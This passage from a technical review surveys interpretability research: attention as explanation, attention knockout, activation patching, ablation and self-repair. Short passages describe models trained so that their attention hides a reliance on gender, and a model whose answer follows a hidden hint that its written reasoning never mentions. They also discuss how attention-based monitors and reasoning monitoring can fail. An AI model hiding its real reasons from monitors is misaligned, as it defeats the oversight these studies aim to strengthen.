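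The comparison somewhat favours gradients because Serrano and Smith computed them for the decision being tested, which ranked items that supported the decision first. Attention weights are never negative, so a heavily weighted sentence may count against the decision, and erasing it then makes the model more confident. Still, anyone using attention to explain a decision needs the supporting evidence, and attention was often a slow way to find it. Even with the better rankings, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the items before the decision changed, so a short list of highlights would not have explained those decisions.

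### The reply: weights that a model would produce

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from its hidden states. Jain and Wallace ignored the hidden states and chose new weights for each text separately, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also considered the task too easy. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier reduces them to one number, so many sets of weights will give the same result. On this view, attention offers an explanation of the prediction, but not necessarily the only one.

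Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones to see whether the model needed attention. On two news tasks, F1 (here between 0 and 1) fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the models from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies without manipulation. It varied little on short film reviews (SST), but it varied so much on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.

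In their main test, they trained a whole second model, the adversary, to copy the original model's predictions while attending differently. Its training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures how much the adversary's predictions differ from the original model's, KL measures how much its attention weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. In the remaining test, a simple classifier that processes each word without its context receives the weights from each model. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this classifier too. The table gives F1 scores, with λ set to 0.001 for the adversary.

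| Task | Recurrent: learned weights | Recurrent: equal weights | Recurrent: adversary | Simple: equal weights | Simple: learned weights | Simple: adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

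The adversary could often attend very differently from the original model without becoming less accurate. On IMDb, it matched the original's F1 even though their attention weights had a divergence of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.693. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that such models exist and that attention is fairly easy to manipulate, but they show that Jain and Wallace overstated how easy it is. On the diabetes dataset, for example, the same λ made the adversary clearly worse.

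The best result for attention in this debate comes from the simple classifier. On SST and IMDb, the original weights improved its performance, while the adversary's weights made it perform much worse than equal weights did. Learned attention therefore tends to pick out words that carry information about the right answer. However, this doesn't show that the recurrent model used those words. The adversary may have relied on hidden states at uninformative words, to which the recurrent layer had carried the information. Its weights would then accurately show which hidden states it relied on, even though they would be useless to a classifier that processes each word separately.

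Tutek and Šnajder also object that the adversary has to copy even the original model's mistakes, so training pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and probably towards similar attention. Very different weights could therefore exist even if the adversary fails to find them. They point out that nobody can tell whether different weights are a false explanation or another true one without knowing which explanations are valid for a text.

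### What disagreement proves

Two measures can disagree without either being wrong if they measure different things. Suppose a reviewer calls a film "dull" and "tedious", and either word is enough for a negative prediction. Deleting one changes little, so both get low leave-one-out scores, although the model may have used both. If attention weights both words heavily, it disagrees with the leave-one-out scores and gives the better account. Agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores doesn't show that attention is wrong, because both measure what happens when one word changes and the others stay the same, so both can miss the same effects. Jain and Wallace say that neither measure is "ground truth".

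Jain and Wallace's use of Kendall's τ adds another difficulty, since it counts the order of every pair of words. A discharge summary in their data has about 2,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant. Two measures could agree on the ten that matter and still have a low τ because they order the rest almost at random. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because two closely related measures may agree even about trivial words. The correlations establish that attention can't stand in for a measurement of how sensitive a model is to single words, but not that attention misdescribes the model.

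Finding a second set of attention weights that gives the same prediction doesn't make the first set unfaithful. If a review contains two damning sentences, one model may rely on the first and another on the second, and an accurate explanation of each model would highlight a different sentence. The shuffling experiment is stronger evidence against faithfulness than the search for alternative weights, because when almost any arrangement of the weights gives the same output, the model's particular arrangement can't have determined the prediction for that text.

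How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants one good reason for a prediction can accept a partial explanation. An auditor checking whether a hiring model uses gender can't, because the model might attend to an applicant's qualifications, which would have been enough to produce its decision, and also use gender. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it makes sense to demand a unique explanation when the goal is to understand the model as a whole, so the two sides disagree less about the use that matters most for safety than their titles suggest.

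### Support or opposition

Attention can find an influential word and still mislead about the direction of its influence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, take the item with the largest score, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the item})$$

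If the item has a positive score, removing it should lower the confidence, so ΔC should be positive. A negative ΔC counts as a violation. For example, suppose a model classifies a restaurant review as negative with a confidence of 0.80 and puts the most attention on "good". If removing "good" raises the confidence to 0.90, then ΔC is −0.10, and "good" was evidence against the prediction.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on six tasks, using models that included two transformers that answer questions about images. They averaged over three ways of removing an item to make the result less dependent on any one of them. The table gives the share of violations for raw attention and for three scores that combine attention with its gradient.

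| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Random guessing about direction would produce violations half the time, so 0.40 is a poor result. Liu and colleagues attribute it largely to the fact that attention weights can't be negative, but their own figures suggest this is only part of the reason. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient leaves every score positive, yet it reduced violations slightly more than adding the sign did, so raw attention evidently also chose the wrong items. Attention weights don't indicate direction, and the test only counts against interpreting them as support. In safety work, where that interpretation is tempting, heavy attention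 to an injected instruction could equally accompany obedience or a refusal that the instruction provoked.

### What people find convincing

People often find attention convincing, which is a separate question from whether it is faithful. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained recurrent classifiers to judge what one party in a sentence feels about another. They also trained a version whose attention had to match the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. In about 700 judgements on one dataset of news text, crowd workers found the ordinary attention sensible 87.9% of the time and the annotation-trained attention 93.3%. In direct comparisons, they preferred the annotation-trained attention in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied.

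The trained attention, which people preferred, was not faithful. A reader checking words from most to least attended would have had to check 17 on average to find the one whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. The words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with an expected 50% for a random ranking. On a second dataset, the same training reduced the average number of words to check from more than eight to about two when the prediction was correct. Annotators had marked fewer than two words per example in that dataset and more than four in the first, and Zhong, Shao and McKeown suspect that the longer annotations included words the model didn't need. Training attention to look sensible can therefore also make it more faithful, but not reliably.

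Despite its title, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) doesn't test attention weights. Akula and Zhu showed 180 people various explanations of an image classifier and found that heatmaps did no more for trust than giving no explanation. The paper calls these heatmaps attention maps, but they came from attribution methods applied to a convolutional network.

Attention can also be made deliberately misleading. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models that relied on gender but whose attention convinced human reviewers that they ignored it. An attention plot supplied by a model's developer is therefore poor evidence in an audit.

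### What carries over to generative models

Information also mixes between positions in today's generative models, because every attention layer in a transformer adds to the mixing. Depth may make the problem worse. When Tutek and Šnajder went from one recurrent layer to three in an IMDb classifier, the drop in F1 from shuffling the attention weights shrank from 13.4 points to 1.4. They call these results far from conclusive, but Liu and colleagues also found more violations as they added layers.

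The shuffling experiments do not show that attention weights have little effect in a language model. The 2019 classifiers had one attention layer and often output a single number. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, and changing the attention weights in an early layer also changes the queries, keys and values in later ones. Serrano and Smith warn that with so many possible outputs, almost anything might change the decision, which would make their own erasure test too crude. The 2019 results are therefore no reason to doubt that steering attention can work.

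Measures of importance are still difficult to compare fairly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in a test that uses each word's score as the probability of keeping that word. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's average 0.2, the test keeps about 60 words out of 100 for the first method and 20 for the second. The first may preserve the model's output better only because more of the text is left. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of words. They also run the test with the original attention weights and again with weights recomputed for the altered text, since words can matter through their content or through their effect on where the model attends.

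Attention can also fail to distinguish success from failure in generative models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that had been told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the attention weight on the word's mention in the instruction, averaged over heads and layers, was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The weight on "do not" was 0.006 either way. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, also found no consistent benefit from shifting attention towards function words such as prepositions. Neither result rules out a useful signal in particular heads, but a monitor that averages attention over the whole model could fail to detect whether the model is following an instruction.

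## Blocking attention between tokens

Comparing attention weights with other scores can't settle whether a particular connection matters, because each score has assumptions of its own. A more direct test is to block the connection and see whether the output changes. This experiment, called attention knockout, has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its output.
2. Choose the source positions S, the target positions T that may no longer attend to them, and the layers and heads to which the block applies.
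3. Run the model again on the same text, replacing the attention score of each chosen pair with minus infinity before the softmax.
4. Compare the two outputs, for instance by the probability of the original answer or by accuracy over many examples.

*Direct or Mediated?* (2026), which applies the method to models that process audio, defines the replacement as follows, where e is the score that position i computes for position j:

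$$\tilde e_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ e_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper mostly uses examples that the model reliably answers correctly, because a block can't spoil an answer that was already a guess.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which studies how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words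 lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first and about the subject later.

Geva and colleagues also concluded that early feed-forward blocks contribute most to collecting facts about the subject. This may not hold for every model, because *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more in Qwen-based models.

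### Removal and amplification

Suppose a position gives three tokens the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Blocking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, just as masking "Never" raised the other weights. *WISH* (2026) derives the general rule that all remaining weights grow by the same factor, here 2.5. Blocking a token therefore removes its contribution and also amplifies all the others.

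*SpargeAttention2* (2026), a paper on making attention cheaper by skipping some connections, separates the two parts. With value vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, the change in the head's output is

$$\text{before} - \text{after} = \underbrace{0.6\,v_1}_{\text{removed}} - \underbrace{(0.45\,v_2 + 0.15\,v_3)}_{\text{added by amplification}}$$

This equals 0.6 times the difference between v₁ and the weighted average of the other two value vectors. In general, a knockout changes a head's output by the blocked weight times the difference between the average blocked value and the average remaining value. Rescaling the remaining weights can therefore make the change smaller or larger than removal without rescaling would, as *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) also concludes.

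Another way to block a token is to set its value vector to zero and leave the attention weights unchanged. The table compares the two interventions when v₂ and v₃ are both the single number 2.

| v₁ | Output before | Output with v₁ set to zero | Output after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| −2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

In the top row, blocking a token that supplied 60% of the output changes nothing, because the other tokens carry the same content. In the middle row, blocking a token that supplied nothing, like an attention sink with an empty value vector, more than doubles the output. Geva and colleagues treat zeroing the values as effectively the same intervention as the knockout, but the two are the same only in that both stop the token's content from passing.

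Attention sinks make the middle row a practical problem. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. Part of their original effect therefore came from blocking the first position, whatever word was there. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) found no comparable first-position effect in Mamba models, which are recurrent and have no softmax over positions. This fits the renormalisation explanation, although Mamba also differs from transformers in other ways.

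*Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes its attention knockout as leaving all other computation intact. But the blocked token receives 20% to 60% of the attention in certain layers, so blocking it there would multiply the remaining attention weights by roughly 1.25 to 2.5.

A larger disturbance in one layer need not produce a larger change in the final output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared both interventions on the first token in a model that controls a robot. On average, masking the token's score disturbed the attention layer's output more than zeroing its value did, but masking changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations. Researchers can check whether a result depends on renormalisation by running both interventions and seeing whether they agree.

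### Relay tokens

Blocking one connection leaves other routes open. In the earlier example, the full stop could carry the injected instruction to the answer. A token that picks up content and passes it on is called a relay token.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (July 2026), Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues investigated why models that answer questions about images often do worse when the question comes before the image. They blocked the answer position in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the question, the image or a random stretch of text of the same size. They tested the model on 250 pairs of yes/no questions. The table gives the change in accuracy.

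| Blocked from the answer position | Question last (accuracy 0.588) | Question first (accuracy 0.576) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| Image | 0.000 | −0.096 |
| Random text | −0.008 | +0.004 |

When the question came last, blocking the answer's direct attention to it lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532. When the question came first, the same block had no effect. But content can still matter to the answer when blocking direct attention to it changes almost nothing. With the question last, blocking attention to the image also had no effect, although the questions were about the image. The question's tokens came after the image and could attend to it, so they could pass on the information the answer needed.

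When the question comes first, the image's tokens could pick up information from it and pass it to the answer. This makes the drop of 0.096 hard to interpret, because blocking attention to the image also blocks whatever its tokens picked up from the question. Abhinandan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the direct route from the question to the answer, so their summary, that the answer "reads the question only when the question follows the image", is too strong.

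Comparing the effects of blocking different attention connections can reveal whether information passes from one token to another through intermediate tokens. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about one image, with and without five irrelevant images. They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly only without the irrelevant images, and 4,118 that it answered correctly either way. They then blocked different connections in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 layers.

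| Blocked connection | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant images to all later positions | 56% | 5% |
| Irrelevant images to all text | 47% | 5% |
| Irrelevant images to the answer position only | 3% | 2% |
| All earlier positions to any image | 10% | 57% |

Most of the repairable interference from the irrelevant images passed through other text tokens, such as those of the question. The direct route to the answer explained 3% of the errors, so someone who tested only that route might have concluded that the images hardly mattered. The mask that Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland placed between retrieved documents leaves a similar indirect route open through the question.

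### Choosing layers and controls

A block can also miss content that moved in an earlier layer. If the block covers only layer 20, the target may have received the content in layer 15 and kept it in its residual stream. Geva and colleagues call this information leakage, and they block several neighbouring layers to reduce it. In GPT-2, blocking the relation's tokens in a single layer had no significant effect, but blocking them across a wider window of layers had a clear effect.

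Blocking attention across a wider window of layers closes more routes between tokens, but it locates the effect less precisely and disturbs the model more. Endy and colleagues used a nine-layer window throughout, which covered 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models and disrupted them much more than the larger ones. *Progressive Cramming* offers a useful compromise by blocking each layer alone, then all layers up to a chosen one, then all layers from a chosen one onwards.

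In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (November 2026) tested both the choice of layers and a good set of controls. They examined Laya, a small model that classifies a text by choosing among options, each with a name and a description. Laya computes each option's score at a marker token placed in front of it. When they moved every name to another option's description, their fine-tuned version of Laya still tended to choose the option with the correct name. They picked which connections to block using two sets of categories and confirmed the result on two others. The table gives the share of questions on which the model followed the misplaced name in the confirmation sets, and its accuracy on all four sets with the names in their original places.

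| Blocked from each marker | Layers | Followed the misplaced name | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Its option's name | 12–15 | 65.0% | 90.6% |
| Its option's name | 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Its option's name | 18–21 | 57.5% | 90.3% |
| Its option's name | all 28 | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Its option's description | 14–17 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| The question | 14–17 | 75.0% | 90.9% |
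| The text to classify | 14–17 | 76.2% | 90.3% |

Blocking attention to the names in a four-layer window in the middle of the model produced most of the effect, and blocking it in any single layer had a smaller effect. Khan and colleagues had predicted in writing that the model would pick up the names in the first third of its layers, and nine of their twelve scorable predictions failed. Attention weights would have been a fair guide to the right layers, since attention to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it across 13 overlapping windows. But across the model's 448 heads, attention to the names had almost no correlation (0.01) with the effect of ablating the head.

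The last two rows are control edges, connections blocked to check that the damage is specific. Because a knockout's effect on a head grows with the attention weight it removes, a good control should carry about as much attention as the connection under test. The question is a strong control by this standard because it received 27.4% of the markers' attention in the middle layers, while the option's own name received about 12% even in the layers where it got the most. Blocking the question changed nothing, even though it moved more attention than blocking the name.

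Other controls are weaker. In *VLA-Trace*, a study of models that control robots, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that blocking a newline token in OpenVLA lowered task success by 0.4 points, while blocking the prompt lowered it by 70.5. A single newline may receive so little attention that blocking it would barely affect almost any model. Abhinandan and colleagues matched their random text to the blocked stretch by size, which is better but doesn't guarantee that the two receive similar attention.

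When a control has no effect, the content it blocks may still be relevant. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3% even when they blocked the markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers. Since a model can hardly classify a text without using it, the content must have reached the markers through other tokens or through two later attention layers that they didn't block.

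### What each result allows us to conclude

If blocking a connection has a large effect and comparable controls have little, the behaviour depends on that connection under that particular intervention. The effect doesn't show what information passed along the connection, or that the model needs it. For example, Shi and colleagues stopped images and text from exchanging information while a robot model called π0.5 processed its input, and success on one set of tasks fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also stopped the model from attending to the text while it generated actions, success recovered to 71.5%, so the exchange wasn't essential for those tasks. The first block had probably distorted the model's internal states for the text, which then led it to generate the wrong actions. The additional block brought no such recovery on three other sets of tasks.

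Repairing errors is usually better evidence than causing them, because there are many ways to break a computation and few to correct it. Huynh and colleagues also made lucky repairs unlikely by requiring the right answer under every rotation of the answer options. But some improvements are hard to interpret. In some Mamba models, Endy and colleagues raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been, by blocking information from the last position to itself in late layers. They have no explanation for this, and it would be rash to infer that the blocked information had been harmful.

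A small effect may mean that the blocked route is minor, or that it is major but has substitutes. Relay tokens may carry the same content, or later layers may compensate for the loss, which is known as self-repair. A small average effect may also come from a few examples with large effects. The drop of 0.056 in Abhinandan and colleagues' study is a net loss of 14 pairs out of 250, with a confidence interval from 5 to 24, so it establishes a dependence but measures its size only roughly.

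A behaviour can also be rare because another route outweighs the one that produces it. Khan and colleagues trained versions of Laya to rely on descriptions instead of names, and these versions followed misplaced names in only 11% to 16% of the sampled questions. When the researchers blocked the descriptions, the figure rose to between 56% and 58%. Training had left the old route in place and strengthened a competing one. Safety training could plausibly do the same to a harmful behaviour, which is a good reason to block the competing route as well as the suspected one.

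If blocking a route has no effect, the model did not need that route in those layers for the tested inputs while the other routes stayed open. This does not show that untrusted text has no influence on an answer. A stronger test is to stop every later position from attending to the text in every layer. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the text to produce it, although the text may still have contributed during the normal run. Only a complete mask that stays in place during use can guarantee that the text has no influence.

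### Testing whether written reasoning matters

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions or mistakes. Monitoring works best if the later steps and the answer depend on what the model wrote. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used attention knockout to test this dependence one sentence at a time. They blocked all later tokens from attending to a given sentence, in all layers and heads, while keeping the text fixed. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token and averaged the logarithm of this change over each later sentence.

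No later token can attend to the blocked sentence, so none can relay its internal state. But the model can still get the sentence's content from later text that repeats it, such as a restated number. An important step may therefore get a low score because the model restated it.

In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, decided in sentence 12 to check this, and later calculated 19. It noticed the discrepancy around sentence 43 and in sentence 66 attributed it to a leading zero, which doesn't count. The knockout showed strong links from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, and from sentence 43 to sentence 65, where the model returned to the discrepancy. These links make sense to a reader, which makes them plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful.

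Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared the knockout with a method that does not alter the model's internals. They had the model rewrite its reasoning 100 times from a given sentence onwards, and checked how often each later sentence still appeared in some form when the given sentence had changed in meaning. Across 20 pieces of reasoning on ten mathematics problems, the two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the measures capture partly different things and rewriting is noisy. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 cases, so the knockout evidently detects some real influence between sentences, but the correlation is too weak to justify trusting any single link. The researchers also warn that the knockout puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and that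 a later step may have several independent causes.

The most worrying case for monitoring is an answer that bypasses the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that changes its answer to match a misleading hint in the prompt, while its reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The paper uses attention masks to compare the model's normal answers with those it gives from the prompt alone and by way of the reasoning. If blocking the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

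The opposite test requires more care because of relay tokens. If an experimenter blocks only the answer from attending to the prompt, the hint can still reach the answer through the internal states of the reasoning tokens, which attended to the prompt earlier. The answer would then seem to follow from the written reasoning even though that reasoning never mentions the hint. To test whether the written reasoning is sufficient, the experimenter must also block the reasoning tokens from attending to the prompt, or give the model the written reasoning without the prompt.

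## Removing and patching attention heads

Blocking attention between tokens tests a connection, but many heads may share that connection. Researchers measure what one head contributes by changing its attention weights or its output and seeing how the model's answer changes. Causal mediation analysis defines how much of an effect passes through the head.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and its output. A mediator is something through which a cause has an indirect effect. For example, if a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease, then the drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

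They changed a text x into an edited text x′ and measured y, the probability of a continuation that goes against a gender stereotype divided by the probability of one that fits it. If z(x) is the mediator's state for the text x, the effects for one text are

$$\text{total} = \frac{y(x', z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1 \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(x', z(x))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1 \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(x, z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1$$

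The direct effect comes from editing the text while keeping the mediator in its original state, and the indirect effect comes from changing only the mediator. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so their ratio, y, was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", y was 13.1, a total effect of about 93. If giving one head the state it has for "man" doubled y to 0.28, with "nurse" still in the text, that head's indirect effect would be 1.

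To test attention, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and treated each head's attention weights as the mediator. The indirect effect is the change in the model's output when the text still contains "she" but the head attends as it would for "he". In four of the five GPT-2 models they tested, the indirect effect through all heads together was larger than the direct effect. This is good evidence that attention weights help cause a transformer's output, which the 2019 experiments on text classifiers couldn't provide.

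In GPT-2 small, ten of the 144 attention heads were enough to match the effect of all 144. The other 134 may still matter, because many of them reduced the effect, and a small group can match a total in which some heads increase the effect and others decrease it.

Effects measured one component at a time also do not always add up to the joint effect. For attention heads, the sum of the separate indirect effects differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0 while the joint effect was 112.3, so testing neurons only one at a time would have missed almost all of the effect.

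### Activation patching

Activation patching is the usual way to measure an indirect effect. A common test case is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". For one head, the procedure is:

1. Choose a second prompt that calls for a different answer, for instance by changing the names.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save the head's output.
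3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let all later parts of the model recompute.
4. Compare the result with an ordinary run, for instance by the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this direction noising, which tests whether a head is necessary for a behaviour. Denoising puts the head's original output into a run on the second prompt and tests whether that is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give opposite results. If either of two heads can supply "Mary", noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the answer requires both heads, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

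Patching a head changes what every later component receives from it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines a narrower version that replaces the head's output only where it enters a single later component. This can separate the routes by which the head affects the answer.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Head ablation works in the same way, but the replacement need not come from a matched prompt. The three common replacements answer different questions.

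| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the head adds nothing? | The head may never produce zero |
| Mean | Its average over a set of texts | What happens without the information that varies between those texts? | The result depends on the set |
| Resample | Its output for another text | What happens if the head responds to a different text? | The result depends on the text drawn |

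*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model, so zero ablation may not be as clean a removal as it looks. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector for every text, plus a small part that depends on the names. Zero ablation removes both, and the damage may come from losing the constant part, which has nothing to do with names. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the texts, which is why *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers them.

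The result of mean ablation depends heavily on which texts the researcher averages over. If a head's output is averaged over harmful requests only, mean ablation keeps whatever the head adds for every harmful request, so the head may wrongly seem unimportant for refusal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They consider a component with a single activation, such as a neuron, and two prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. If the activation is a for the original prompt and a′ for its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing it with a value v gives a "dose" of

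$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Suppose the activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Replacing the 3 with the average, 2, gives a dose of 0, and replacing it with the partner's value gives −1. Replacing it with zero, called zero ablation, gives −2, which is a signal for "false" twice as strong as a false statement would produce. If the activations were 11 and 9, zero ablation would give a dose of −10. A large effect from zero ablation may therefore come from a signal that the experimenter added.

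### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it was, because later parts of the model may compensate for its loss. Researchers usually measure this in logits, the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. A head's direct effect, in this literature, is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. (In mediation analysis, the direct effect is what bypasses the head.) Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

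$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An experimenter who measured only the drop in the logit would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer compensated by contributing more to the correct answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which had been lowering the logit of the model's preferred token, lowered it less. For most prompts and layers, ablation reduced this logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it, even though ablation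 also deprives later layers of information, which might have been expected to reduce the logit further.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Part of it does not involve any other component taking over. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

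$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the stream's length offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

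On average, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, measured on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to clip each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which would be a smaller amount whenever repair is incomplete. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in a small model, the scaling factor S shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

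### Later tests of self-repair

Two later studies found a smaller role for normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used prompts like the one about Mary and John. When they zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name, the output lost 0.97 logits less than those heads had contributed, because the rest of the model made up the difference. Copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this. These heads lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict, so they have less to suppress once the retrieving heads are gone. Other components supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

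In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments on true and false statements, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This doesn't refute the earlier figure of 30%, because they replaced activations with those from the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm. But researchers can't apply a 30% correction to every ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues also dispute that models react to damage at all. They propose that some components always oppose a signal, and that ablation merely reveals this by removing what they oppose. If a component's contribution to the answer is E, then

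$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where λ is the dose from before, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on it, and γ is negative for a component that opposes the signal. Of 81 components that the signal could reach in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested one task and chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the account may not cover all self-repair.

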